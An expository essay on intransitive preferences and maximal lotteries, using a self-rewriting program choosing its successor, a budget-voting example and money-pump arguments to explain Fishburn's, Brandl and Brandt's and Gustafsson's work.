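Two questions are enough to find φ for the program with its three successors. The first is which mixture of B and C is as good as A. The answer, as before, is 3/4 B and 1/4 C, so φ(C,A) is three times φ(A,B). The second is which mixture of A and C is as good as B. The answer is 2/3 A and 1/3 C, so φ(B,C) is twice φ(A,B). The theory then predicts that C is as good as a mixture of 2/5 A and 3/5 B. If the program names a different mixture, no φ represents its choices, so symmetry is testable for a circle of three, despite Fishburn's doubts.

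Expected utility needs one more condition, *independence*: if an agent prefers p to q, it must still prefer p after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The program violates this. It prefers A to B with strength 1. But if each comes with a half chance of C instead, the expected strength of the A mixture against the B mixture is

¼φ(A,B) + ¼φ(A,C) + ¼φ(C,B) = ¼(1 − 3 − 2) = −1,

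so the program now prefers the mixture with B. The shared chance of C doesn't cancel, because the two lotteries draw separately and one may yield C when the other does not. When φ(x,y) = u(x) − u(y), the expected strength is just the expected utility of one lottery minus that of the other, so the shared part does cancel.

Measuring a person's strengths in this way would be hard, because it means finding the probabilities at which the person is indifferent, and Agranov and Ortoleva's students varied their answers most when neither lottery was clearly better. How often someone chooses x over y is not a reliable measure of strength either. Birnbaum gives a standard counterexample. Suppose someone chooses a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris half the time. They will always choose Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but they may still choose Rome plus a dollar over Paris only half the time. Measured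 by frequency, their preference for the extra dollar would be as strong as a preference can be. Butler and Pogrebna let their students say whether they preferred a gamble slightly or strongly, but such answers only rank preferences by strength and don't show how many times stronger one is than another.

### Regret and large differences

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed *regret theory* in 1982. It suggests a psychological source for φ. A person who chooses one gamble and wins x may compare x with the prize y that the other gamble would have paid. On this reading, φ(x,y) measures how much better it is to have x and miss y than to have y and miss x.

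The theories differ in how they treat a large difference, such as the one between £15 and £5. If φ(15,5) equals φ(15,10) + φ(10,5), and the same holds for all amounts of money, the person has ordinary expected-utility preferences. In regret theory, φ(15,5) is larger than the sum, because missing out on £10 hurts more than twice as much as missing out on £5. Under the probable-winner rule, every difference counts as 1, so φ(15,5) is 1 and the sum is 2.

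Birnbaum covers all three cases with one formula, which raises the difference between the values of two prizes to a power β. A β of 1 gives expected utility and a larger β gives regret. As β shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches the probable-winner rule. Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that circular preferences can be rational when they arise because differences aren't additive.

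The students' usual circle, with Y preferred to X, Z to Y and X to Z, runs in the direction that regret theory predicts. Birnbaum's formula produces it if, for example, £x has a value of x^0.4 and β is 1.3, but only if the person compares the prizes in the order listed (£27 with £15, £5 with £15 and £5 with £3), as though a single draw decided both gambles. If the draws are independent, as Fishburn's expected strength assumes, the formula never produces this circle. A less restricted φ could, but the students may have compared the prizes column by column. If they did, their circles are evidence that large differences matter more than in proportion to their size, but not that people choose by expected strength.

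### A circle doesn't settle the lottery

The program's circle is compatible with all of the following strengths:

| φ(A,B), φ(B,C), φ(C,A) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1, 8, 27 | 8/36 | 27/36 | 1/36 |

The first row uses only the directions of the preferences, the second uses the strengths as stated, and the third uses their cubes. The strongest and weakest preferences are the same in the last two rows, but B's probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The circle alone guarantees only that each successor gets a positive probability, and any lottery that gives all three a positive probability is maximal for some choice of strengths.

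A program that already has preferences between lotteries can't freely choose a row. If it is indifferent between A and the mixture of 3/4 B and 1/4 C, the 27 in the third row is wrong. But a program might have only a procedure that takes two successors and returns the better one. Such a program can't compare mixtures, so its maximal lottery is undetermined until it adopts a further rule.

### Counting only the direction

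The simplest rule sets every strength to 1. The expected strength of p against q is then the probability that p yields the preferred option minus the probability that q does, so the agent prefers whichever lottery is more likely to yield the option it prefers. This is the probable-winner rule applied to successors instead of sums of money.

The rule's main attraction is that it uses only information the agent has, namely which option it prefers in each pair. An agent that misjudges the strength of a preference, but not its direction, therefore still gets the same lottery. The rule also gives a single lottery on any menu without ties, by Laffond and colleagues' theorem about odd numbers.

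In some situations, only winning the comparison matters. Butler and Pogrebna imagine a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio does best, regardless of the margin. Someone who only wants to win should choose the option more likely to win in each pair, even if the choices form a circle. Butler adds that such a person would do worse by forcing the choices into an order.

For most other purposes, the rule ignores too much. It ranks a 2/3 chance of £10.01, and otherwise nothing, above £10 for certain, because the gamble is more likely to pay more. Similarly, suppose a program slightly prefers B to C but would find a fourth successor, D, disastrous. Under the rule, it should still choose a lottery with a 51% chance of B and a 49% chance of D over C for certain. The rule also gives a weak preference as much influence as a strong one. As φ(A,B) shrinks towards zero, an agent that weighs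 strengths gives C less and less probability, while the signs-only rule keeps C at 1/3 and then drops it to zero once the preference reverses.

The result also depends on what the agent counts as an option. Suppose a person who follows the probable-winner rule must choose a lottery over the gambles X, Y and Z. If they treat amounts of money as the options, the strength of X over Y is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, because X pays more than Y with probability 2/3 and less with probability 1/3. The strength of Y over Z is also 1/3, and that of Z over X is 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9. The maximal lottery then gives X and Z probability 3/7 each and Y probability 1/7. If the person instead treats the gambles as the options and counts only which one they prefer in each pair, the maximal lottery gives each gamble probability 1/3.

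The program faces the same ambiguity, because it can't foresee everything a successor will do. It could count which successor it prefers or which outcomes it prefers, and the two counts may lead to different lotteries.

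## A hundred delegates and four budget proposals

A program that can only tell which of two successors is better can't tell how much better it is. But if the program judges successors by several criteria, it can count how many favour each one and use the counts as strengths of preference. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this counting with a public finance example in which people take the place of criteria.

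A hundred delegates must divide a nation's tax budget between four departments. Four parties have each made a proposal:

| | Education | Transport | Health | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| **B** | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| **C** | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| **D** | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The delegates rank the proposals in four different ways, from best to worst:

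- 25 delegates: A, B, C, D
- 20 delegates: B, A, C, D
- 45 delegates: C, A, D, B
- 10 delegates: D, B, C, A

Let φ(x,y) be the *margin* of x over y, meaning the number of delegates who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Seventy delegates prefer A to B and 30 prefer B to A, so φ(A,B) = 40. The other margins follow in the same way:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
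| **B** | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| **C** | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| **D** | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Majorities also prefer C to D and D to B, so B, C and D form a second cycle. Every proposal loses to at least one other.

In the circle of A, B and C, each proposal's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. These margins are 10 for A, 10 for B and 40 for C, so the lottery gives A and B probability 1/6 each and C 2/3. Its score against D is 80/6 − 10/6 + 160/3 = 65, so it remains the only maximal lottery when D is added to the menu.

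If the delegates treat the probabilities as shares, they can adopt a budget that is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C. Education then gets 25%, transport 26.7%, health 30% and the military 18.3%.

The calculation assumes that each delegate compares mixtures by the probable-winner rule. The 25 delegates who rank the proposals A, B, C, D prefer a mixture of 2/3 A and 1/3 C to B, because a draw from it beats B two times out of three. They are indifferent between C and an even mixture of A and D. This is a possible way to choose between lotteries, but a less plausible way to choose between budgets. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions exclude diminishing returns to spending and departments that complement or substitute for one another.

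### One agent as a committee

The program's 1-2-3 menu could also come from a committee whose votes are test results. Suppose the program runs twelve tests on its possible successors. Three tests rank them A, B, C, four rank them C, A, B, and five rank them B, C, A. A then beats B by seven tests to five, B beats C by eight to four, and C beats A by nine to three. The margins of 2, 4 and 6 are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, so the maximal lottery again chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

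We can build such a committee for any menu with whole-number strengths. One ranking starts with x, then y, and lists the other options in some order. A second ranking lists the other options in reverse order and ends with x, then y. Together they add 2 to the margin of x over y and cancel out in every other comparison. With enough such pairs of rankings, we can produce any table of strengths, with every strength doubled. Calling an agent a committee therefore explains its cyclic preferences only if the agent really has the criteria in question.

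It also assumes that each criterion ranks the options without cycles, and that only the direction of each comparison matters. A test on which A runs a thousand times faster than B counts no more than one on which B runs 1% faster than A. This avoids having to decide how to trade speed against accuracy, but it discards information the program may have.

The agent must also decide what counts as one criterion. Suppose the delegates' rankings came from a hundred tests, and the program mistakenly double-counted the 20 tests that rank the options B, A, C, D. A's margins over B, C and D would become 20, 10 and 100, and A would win outright. A program that can't determine whether "speed" and "response time" are one criterion or two may be unable to determine which lottery is maximal.

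### Arrow's conditions

Why not require the committee to produce an orderly ranking? The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 what this would cost. He considered rules that turn any collection of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and imposed two conditions:

- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone ranks x at least as high as y, and someone ranks it higher, the collective ranking puts x above y.
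- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective comparison of x and y depends only on how individuals compare x and y, and not on where they rank anything else.

Only dictatorships, in which one individual's strict preferences always prevail, meet both conditions. For a program with several criteria, this means letting a single criterion settle every comparison on which it isn't neutral. Relaxing transitivity to require only that the collective preferences contain no cycles doesn't help much. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that some arbitrary distribution of power remains under any such rule.

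Brandl and Brandt allow circles and add lotteries to the menu. They also require *anonymity*, meaning the rule treats all delegates alike. They prove that exactly one rule then satisfies Arrow's conditions. It adds up the margins and compares lotteries by expected strength. Without anonymity, the rule can be a weighted sum, so a program may give some criteria more weight than others.

The preferences of the 100 delegates illustrate the Pareto condition for mixtures. The delegates in the groups of 25, 20 and 10 are all indifferent between C and an even mixture of A and D, and the other 45 prefer C. The committee must therefore prefer C too. Its expected strength of preference for C over the mixture is 10/2 + 80/2 = 45.

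The result also explains why each delegate follows the probable-winner rule. If the theory allows a wide enough variety of preferences, this rule is the only way of comparing lotteries that is compatible with Arrow's conditions and anonymity. "Wide enough" means, among other things, that the theory favours no option in advance, that a delegate may be indifferent between all options, and that for any preferences a delegate may have, the reverse preferences are also allowed.

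Adding up scores instead of margins would violate independence. Suppose a program rates three successors, A, B and C, for speed and accuracy. The two criteria have no common unit, so the program scales each one to give the best successor 1 and the worst 0. A, B and C score 1, 0 and 0 for speed, and 1/3, 1 and 0 for accuracy. A's total of 4/3 beats B's total of 1. If B's speed score were 1/2, B would win with 3/2, although A would still be faster and B more accurate. Only B's place on the speed scale has changed, and A and C set that scale, so the choice between A and B depends on C.

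This argument doesn't apply if the program has a common unit. If speed and accuracy both translate into money saved, for example, the program can add up the savings, so its preferences have no cycle and it doesn't need a lottery. The case for the committee is strongest when the criteria are hard to compare.

### Changing the menu

Removing D from the delegates' menu changes nothing, but removing any other proposal has a large effect:

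| Menu | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | – |
| A, B, D | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| A, C, D | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, D | – | 4/5 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | – | – |

Without C, nothing beats A, so A gets probability 1. Removing A instead leaves the cycle of B, C and D, and D's probability rises from 0 to 1/10.

As in the program's own circle, B's chances depend on C. Adding C to the menu of A and B raises B's probability from 0 to 1/6. Without B, every lottery except C itself would lose to C, and C loses to B, so the maximal lottery must include B.

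*Random dictatorship*, which draws a delegate at random and adopts that delegate's favourite, never has this effect. It gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 25%, 20%, 45% and 10%. If C drops out, its 45 supporters move to A, which rises to 70%, while B and D stay the same. Removing an option never lowers another option's probability. But random dictatorship gives D a 10% chance, although 90 of the 100 delegates prefer A to D and 90 prefer C to D.

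Maximal lotteries do meet the two requirements for consistent choice from changing menus, contraction and expansion. Because of contraction, dropping D, which had probability zero, doesn't change the lottery. Because of expansion, if the delegates still choose 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C when a new proposal, E, replaces D, they must also choose that lottery when D and E are both available.

Sen proved in 1971 that, on finite menus without lotteries, an agent meets both requirements exactly when it chooses the best options according to some fixed preference. That preference can't contain a circle, or some menus would have no best option. Brandl and Brandt prove a counterpart for menus that contain every mixture of their members. An agent meets both requirements exactly when it chooses the best lotteries according to a continuous and convex preference. Transitivity is not needed. (The theorem assumes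 that the agent's choices don't jump as the menu changes gradually. It also assumes that an agent choosing between two lotteries and their mixtures picks one of the two or accepts the whole range.)

A stronger version of expansion does require transitivity. Under this version, if an agent finds two lotteries equally acceptable on a small menu, a larger menu can't make only one of them acceptable. The delegates violate this. When they are offered only A, the maximal lottery and mixtures of the two, they are indifferent between all of them, because the maximal lottery ties with everything in its support. When they are offered all mixtures of A, B and C, they accept the maximal lottery but not A, because A loses to C. Anyone who finds the stronger requirement compelling will therefore reject the claim that the delegates choose consistently. But the case for the requirement is weaker here than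 it looks, because adding C to the menu gives the delegates a reason to reject A but not the lottery.

### A thousand versions of C

Adding near-copies of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others, because the copies split the probability of the original. Suppose the 100 rankings are again a program's test results, and the program produces a thousand versions of C by renaming variables or reordering some instructions. Each version has the same margins as C over A, B and D. A and B keep probability 1/6 each, and the thousand versions share C's 2/3.

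The versions share the 2/3 in the proportions of the maximal lottery the program would use if they were the only options. If one version beats all the others, it takes the entire 2/3. If three versions form a cycle with strengths 1, 2 and 3, they get 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 of the 2/3, which is 2/9, 1/3 and 1/9.

This lottery scores the same as before against A, B or D, because only the total probability of the versions matters, and that is still 2/3. Against any one of the versions, the chances of A and B contribute −10/6 and +10/6, which cancel out. The rest of the score comes from the versions' own maximal lottery, which can't score below zero against any of them.

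The versions don't have to be exactly equivalent. Suppose a version C′ beats A on one more test than C does, so its margin over A is 12 instead of 10. It ties with C, and its other margins are the same as C's. The maximal lottery then gives A 5/31, B 6/31 and C′ 20/31. C gets nothing, but C and C′ together have about 65%, close to the original 67%. A tiny improvement can therefore decide which version of C the program might become, but it hardly changes the odds between C's versions and their rivals.

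### Two conditions that single out maximal lotteries

Brandl and colleagues call the sharing rule for near-copies *composition-consistency*. It applies to options that are adjacent in every ranking. A weaker condition, *cloning-consistency*, requires only that adding such copies not change the probabilities of the other options, however the copies divide their own share.

*Population-consistency* concerns the criteria instead of the options. If a rule selects the same lottery for two separate groups of criteria, it must also select that lottery for the two groups combined. The groups might be a program's performance tests and its security tests. A lottery that is maximal for each group scores at least zero against every successor in both. Combining the groups adds their margins, so the lottery still scores at least zero against every successor.

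No rule without lotteries can satisfy both population-consistency and cloning-consistency, even if it allows ties. Brandl and colleagues proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only rule using lotteries that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency.

Random dictatorship satisfies the first but not the second. Suppose C comes in two versions, and the 45 delegates who rank C first prefer version 1, while the other 55 prefer version 2. Random dictatorship gives version 1 all 45% and version 2 nothing. But if the two versions were the only options, version 2 would get 55%, so composition-consistency requires it to get 55% of C's share.

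Cubing each margin has the opposite fault. Suppose two groups of tests each produce a circle among A, B and C with equal margins. The margins of A, B and C over D are 6, −4 and −4 in one group, and −4, 6 and −4 in the other. With cubes, an even draw among A, B and C beats D in both groups, because 216 − 64 − 64 is positive. Once the groups merge, the margins over D are 2, 2 and −8. Their cubes add up to −496, so the even draw loses to D.

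A rule that uses only the direction of each majority fails in a similar way. If the other three proposals have margins over D of 2, 2 and −10 in one group and −10, 2 and 2 in the other, D loses two of its three comparisons in each group but wins two of three when the groups merge. Population-consistency is a reason for a program with a committee of criteria to use the margins themselves rather than their signs or cubes.

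The 2016 proof describes an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. In June 2026, Brandl and Brandt restated the theorem for finite numbers of voters and weakened one of its assumptions. The rule may select several lotteries, in which case it must also select every mixture of them. It must also meet four background conditions:

- **Homogeneity.** Copying the whole electorate any number of times changes nothing.
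- **Faithfulness.** With one voter and two options, the rule doesn't select only the option that the voter likes less.
- **Continuity.** If adding a fixed small group to any number of copies of an electorate always makes a certain lottery the only choice, that lottery is among the choices of the electorate alone.
- **Resolvability.** If the rule selects several lotteries, adding some single voter can reduce them to one.

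Most of these conditions are necessary. Without faithfulness, for example, the rule could reverse every ranking and then select the maximal lotteries. Without resolvability, it could accept every lottery on every menu. Brandl and Brandt leave open whether the theorem needs homogeneity.

The uniqueness result assumes infinitely many possible options, although each menu is finite. If only five options could ever exist, another rule would also meet all the conditions, and it would sometimes select lotteries that aren't maximal. The assumption suits a program choosing its successor better than it suits most electorates, because there is no limit to the number of programs one could write.

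How much the theorem should count depends on what its two main conditions protect against. Brandl and colleagues point to a planner who might manipulate the result by splitting up the electorate or adding variants of an option. A program that writes its own list of successors and sorts its own tests is in a similar position. The conditions don't protect against entering the same test twice, because that changes the electorate itself.

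### Menus without end

An infinite menu may have no maximal lottery. Suppose there is a possible successor for every whole number, each with slightly more memory than the last, and the program always prefers more memory, with strength 1 whatever the difference. These preferences contain no cycle, but there is no best successor. There is no maximal lottery either, because any lottery gives almost all its probability to successors below some number N, and the program prefers successor N to that lottery. *Open Problem in Voting Theory* describes the same difficulty as a game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins.

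The program chooses the last successor on the menu, whether the menu stops at a million or a billion, so its choice keeps changing as the limit rises.

Some infinite menus still have a maximal lottery. Suppose the successors differ only in the setting of a circular dial, and φ(x,y) is the sine of the clockwise angle from x to y. Every setting loses to the one a quarter of a turn before it, but a uniform draw over the whole dial scores zero against every setting because the sines cancel out, so it is maximal. In general, a maximal lottery exists if the menu is *compact*, which for points on a line or in a space means closed and bounded, and the strengths of preference vary continuously with the options. The whole numbers are not compact because they are unbounded. If a program's successors must fit into a fixed amount of memory, its menu is finite, so a maximal lottery exists, though the menu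 is far too long to list.

### Bare majorities and lotteries over lotteries

When each delegate or test counts equally, a majority with the same favourite decides the outcome. Suppose four of the 25 delegates who rank the proposals A, B, C, D switch to C, A, D, B. C is now the favourite of 49 delegates, but its probability is still 2/3, while A falls to 1/30 and B rises to 3/10. If two more delegates switch, C has 51 supporters and gets probability 1, even if the other 49 delegates consider it a disaster. In the same way, a program could have to choose a successor that does best on 51 minor tests but fails 49 important ones. The program could give the important tests more weight, but any test with more than half the total weight would decide the choice alone.

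Counting can also select an option that is worse than some lottery on every criterion. Suppose a program has three tests and four possible successors. Three of the successors are specialists, each scoring 1 on its own test and 0 on the other two. The fourth is a generalist that scores 0.2 on all three. The generalist beats each specialist on two tests out of three, so it gets probability 1. But an even draw among the specialists has an expected score of 1/3 on every test.

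A series of posts that begins with *Voting Theory Introduction* (Garrabrant, 2022) proposes a remedy, the *maximal lottery-lottery*. It treats every lottery as an option, so the agent chooses a lottery over lotteries. Two of these are compared by drawing a lottery from each and picking a test at random. The drawn lottery with the higher expected score on that test wins. A lottery-lottery is maximal if no other is more likely to beat it than to lose to it. The agent draws a lottery from the maximal lottery-lottery and then draws its successor from that lottery.

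In the example, the even draw among the specialists now beats the generalist on all three tests. But it loses on two tests to a lottery that gives two specialists probability 1/2 each, so there is a new circle, this time among lotteries. One solution is to choose the three specialists' probabilities at random so that each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2/3. A rival lottery with an expected score of s on some test wins that test with probability at most 3s/2. Its three expected scores add up to at most 1, so it wins no more than half the tests on average. Overall, each specialist has a 1/3 chance of becoming the successor, and the generalist has none.

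*Open Problem in Voting Theory* relates such problems to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two officers divide their forces among several battlefields and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. In the example, the tests are the battlefields and the expected scores are the forces.

This remedy uses information that plain counting ignores, but a majority can still decide the outcome. If A alone has the top score on 51 of 100 tests, choosing A with certainty beats every other lottery on those 51 tests, whatever the scores on the other 49.

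It is also hard to prove that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. If the agent considers only finitely many lotteries, such as those whose probabilities are multiples of 1%, the usual game-theory argument shows that one does. If it considers all lotteries, the strengths are no longer continuous, because a test's result flips as soon as one lottery's expected score overtakes the other's. *Open Problem in Voting Theory* conjectured that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists and computed approximations for three candidates and three voters. Two grids, one finer than the other, gave nearly the same chances of election, (0.262, 0.415, 0.323) and (0.263, 0.417, 0.320).

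In spring 2024, a writer using the name Lorxus announced a proof, which LessWrong's *Voting Theory* page lists as *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*. The person who posed the conjecture objected that the proof changed the definition. Lorxus compares lotteries by the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities, which amounts to the Nash bargaining solution. Lorxus accepted that this left the original conjecture unproved.

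The new definition answers the complaint about bare majorities. If A scores 1 and B scores 0 on 51 tests, and the reverse on the other 49, the geometric mean is highest when A has probability 51% and B 49%. But the geometric mean gives each lottery a single number, so its ranking of lotteries has no cycles to resolve. It also depends on where zero is set on each test's scale, since a lottery with an expected score of zero on any test has a geometric mean of zero.

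The original conjecture appears to be false. A later reply gives a counterexample with three options, x, y and z, and 25 voters. Eight voters value only x, eight value x and z equally but not y, eight prefer y to z and z to x by equal steps, and one values only z. The counterexample has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and its author credits AI with most of the disproof. A program can still find a maximal lottery-lottery on any finite grid, but for some sets of tests, a lottery outside the grid will beat the lottery-lottery it finds.

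## An agent that reconsiders after the draw

Suppose the program draws from the maximal lottery on the 1-2-3 menu and gets B, but has not yet rewritten itself. Before the draw, it preferred no alternative to the lottery, but now it prefers A to the B it has drawn.

After drawing B, the program would pay nothing to draw again, because B ties with the lottery, as does every option in the support. But it prefers A to B with strength 1. If it switches to A, it will prefer C with strength 3, and if it then switches to C, it will prefer B with strength 2. If the draw had given A or C, the program would have entered the same cycle at a different point.

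### Redrawing after some results

Free redraws can spoil the lottery, even though each redraw is exactly as good as the result it replaces. They are harmless if the program redraws whatever the result, because the chances stay at 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. But suppose it redraws once if it gets A, and keeps B or C. It then ends with A, B and C with probabilities 1/9, 2/3 and 2/9. This lottery scores 1/9 − 4/9 = −1/3 against B, so the program would rather have B for certain.

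The economists Faruk Gul and Outi Lantto would find this strange. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) describes someone deciding how to get to work. One of their best plans is to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny. Another is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny should then be a best plan too. Otherwise the person can't decide what to do in the rain without also deciding what to do in the sun.

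The program's best plans don't combine in this way. "Always redraw" and "never redraw" are both best plans, but "redraw only after A" is not. Gul and Lantto prove that, for well-behaved transitive preferences, best plans combine exactly when the preferences satisfy *betweenness*, which means that someone indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The program's preferences satisfy betweenness, since expected strength is an average, but they aren't transitive, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

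### Paying to go round the circle

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an example from the 1950s. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, for the extra prestige, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate is back to his first offer and has lost $60.

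The program could lose money in the same way by paying £1 to exchange B for A, £1 to exchange A for C, and £1 to exchange C for B. (Assume here and below that a few pounds can break a tie but can't reverse any of the program's preferences among successors.)

This *money pump* only works on an agent that ignores its own later choices. Suppose the program knows that exactly three offers are coming and reasons backwards from the last. If it held C, it would pay to return to B. Moving from A to C would therefore leave it with B after paying three fees, and it would rather have A after paying one. So it accepts the first offer and refuses the second, paying £1 for a successor it prefers to B.

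Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that works despite this foresight. Applied to the program, it starts with B and runs as follows:

1. An exploiter asks for £1 to go away and leave the program with B.
2. If the program refuses, the exploiter offers C in exchange for B.
3. If the program refuses again, the exploiter offers A in exchange for B.

Accepting any offer ends the process. The program correctly predicts that it would accept A at the last step, so at the second step it is choosing between C and A, and it would take C. At the first step, it is therefore choosing between C and B minus £1. It prefers B minus £1, so it pays. It could have kept B without paying by refusing all three offers, but it correctly predicts that it wouldn't refuse them all.

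Gustafsson argues that this shows cyclic preferences are irrational even if nobody ever makes such offers, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on whom it happens to meet. The practical danger, however, does depend on the agent's circumstances. *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a 2015 post about agents under pressure to modify themselves, points out that the pressure grows with the number of related decisions. An agent that makes trillions of them has a lot to lose, but one that makes a single decision has no such reason to become an expected-utility maximiser. Even if Gustafsson is right, a program that will rewrite itself once, with nobody trading against it, could lose nothing by having cyclic preferences.

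### Keeping the lottery undrawn

Brandl and Brandt reply that a money pump never offers the agent all the available lotteries at once. The pump moves the agent along the three edges of the triangle of lotteries, one pair of options at a time, and never offers it the interior, where the maximal lottery lies. They argue that an agent that could choose any mixture would pick the maximal lottery and would not be tempted to exchange it later.

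This reply is right as long as nobody draws from the lottery. If the program holds the lottery and someone offers it A, B, C or any mixture of them in exchange, the offer ties with what it has, and the smallest fee makes it refuse. But the reply doesn't cover offers that come with a payment, because even a small payment makes the program accept. It would give up the lottery for A plus a penny, and once it held A, it would pay to exchange A for C.

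It also works for divisible goods, such as the delegates' budget, because no later draw turns the mixture into a single proposal. A program could try dividing its time in a similar way, running as A for 8 hours a day, as B for 12 and as C for 4. Each successor would then have to hand over on schedule. A successor that shared the program's cyclic preferences would want to hand over early, at least if it preferred the next successor to itself, and one that ranked itself first would not want to hand over at all.

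The reply fails if the program can still exchange the result after the draw, as another of Gustafsson's pumps shows. Suppose all three strengths are 1, so that the maximal lottery gives each successor probability 1/3. Before the draw, an exploiter asks for £1 to go away. If the program refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers, for £2, to swap A for C, B for A, or C for B, depending on the result.

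The program predicts that it will accept whatever the result, and that each successor will still have probability 1/3, since A's third goes to C, B's third goes to A, and C's third goes to B. The exchanges would cost £2, so the program pays £1 to prevent them, although it could have kept the same lottery without paying by refusing every offer.

With strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the exchanges do change the chances, to 1/2 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/3 for C. But the original lottery ties with every lottery over A, B and C, so only the fees matter, and the program again pays £1.

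Each exchange gives the program something it prefers to the result it drew, but if the preferences are equally strong, the exchanges leave it with the same lottery. Gustafsson notes that cyclic preferences bring two plausible principles into conflict. The first is that an agent should prefer a gamble that turns out better in every possible case. The second is that it should prefer a gamble that gives better versions of the same prizes with the same probabilities, whichever events bring them about. If the exchanges cost a little, the agent should make them according to the first principle but not according to the second. An agent that compares lotteries by expected strength follows the second principle before the draw. After the draw only one case is left, so it compares B with A and wants to exchange.

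### Risks that did not come about

Peter Fishburn, whose theory of preference underlies the maximal lottery, didn't think that money pumps discredit cyclic preferences. Brandl and Brandt quote him as saying that the argument "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world. The exploiter counts gains in money, and amounts of money always have a consistent order, but the agent's preferences among the options don't. In *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (1991), Fishburn contrasts researchers who blame intransitive preferences on faulty experiments or careless choices with others who think that reasoned comparison may produce them. In a later summary, he sees some merit in the usual case for transitivity, including people's desire for order in practical affairs. But he doesn't accept transitivity as an undeniable requirement of rationality, because he believes that reasonable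 people sometimes have cyclic preferences.

This defends having cyclic preferences but doesn't tell the program what to do with B. An argument by the economist Mark Machina might. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) defended agents who violate the independence condition of expected utility. Critics charged that such agents make plans they later want to break. According to Gul and Lantto, Machina replied that this charge assumes *consequentialism*, the principle that an agent should choose among its remaining options as if the rest of the decision tree had never existed. An agent that violates independence has already rejected this kind of separation. For such an agent, a risk that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but that doesn't make it irrelevant.

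Gustafsson retells Machina's best-known example. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. The coin comes up for Abigail. If the mother ignored the toss, she would face the same choice as before and would want to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has already had his chance.

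Suppose the program reasons in the same way after drawing B. It compares two complete plans, not just B with A, and still counts the 1/3 chance of A and the 1/6 chance of C that it faced before the draw. The plan of keeping every result gives the maximal lottery. The plan of exchanging B for A gives A with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6. These two lotteries tie, so the program no longer has a reason to switch to A.

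The same holds on every menu. Any plan for what to do after the draw amounts to a lottery over the menu, and there is no lottery the agent prefers to the maximal one. An agent that always judges complete plans will therefore never prefer to exchange its result. It will refuse the £2 exchange. Since it knows this in advance, it has no reason to pay £1 before the draw.

The program must also refuse exchanges that only tie. If it draws B and then accepts A for free, its plan gives A with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6, which isn't maximal. It then prefers, with strength 3/2, to switch from A to C, and an exploiter can charge for that switch. So under Machina's argument, the program may keep B but has no positive reason to.

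Gul and Lantto accept that an agent may choose differently after a chance event if it has lost or gained something through the event. But they argue that if everything it could have chosen at the start is still available, it has lost nothing and should find the same choices acceptable as before. They set aside the mother's case as a matter of fairness that arises because the treat can't be divided.

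Under their condition, the program should be as willing to draw after getting B as it was before, as long as A, B, C and every lottery over them remain available. The same applies after every later result, so no result has to be final. The program should also be willing to redraw after A but keep B or C, which would change the probabilities of the final results. Machina's argument is more convincing if the draw makes some of the options unavailable.

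People do change their minds after a draw, at least when fairness is involved. Aydin, Barton and colleagues give an example in which two equally deserving households will share ten red and ten blue lottery tickets. One household already holds all the red tickets, and someone has to allocate the blue ones. In their experiment, participants most commonly chose the allocation that was fair before the draw, then switched once they knew the winning colour. The experiment doesn't involve cyclic preferences, but it shows that a fair draw may not satisfy people once they know its result. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, revisit the debate about plans and later choices for such preferences about fairness.

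### Reasons to stick to the result

Gustafsson rejects Machina's reading of the mother's case. He thinks she cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat without one" are different outcomes. Once we describe them properly, the mother can ignore the chance that Benjamin had and still not want to toss again. He argues that paths an agent can no longer take are like sunk costs.

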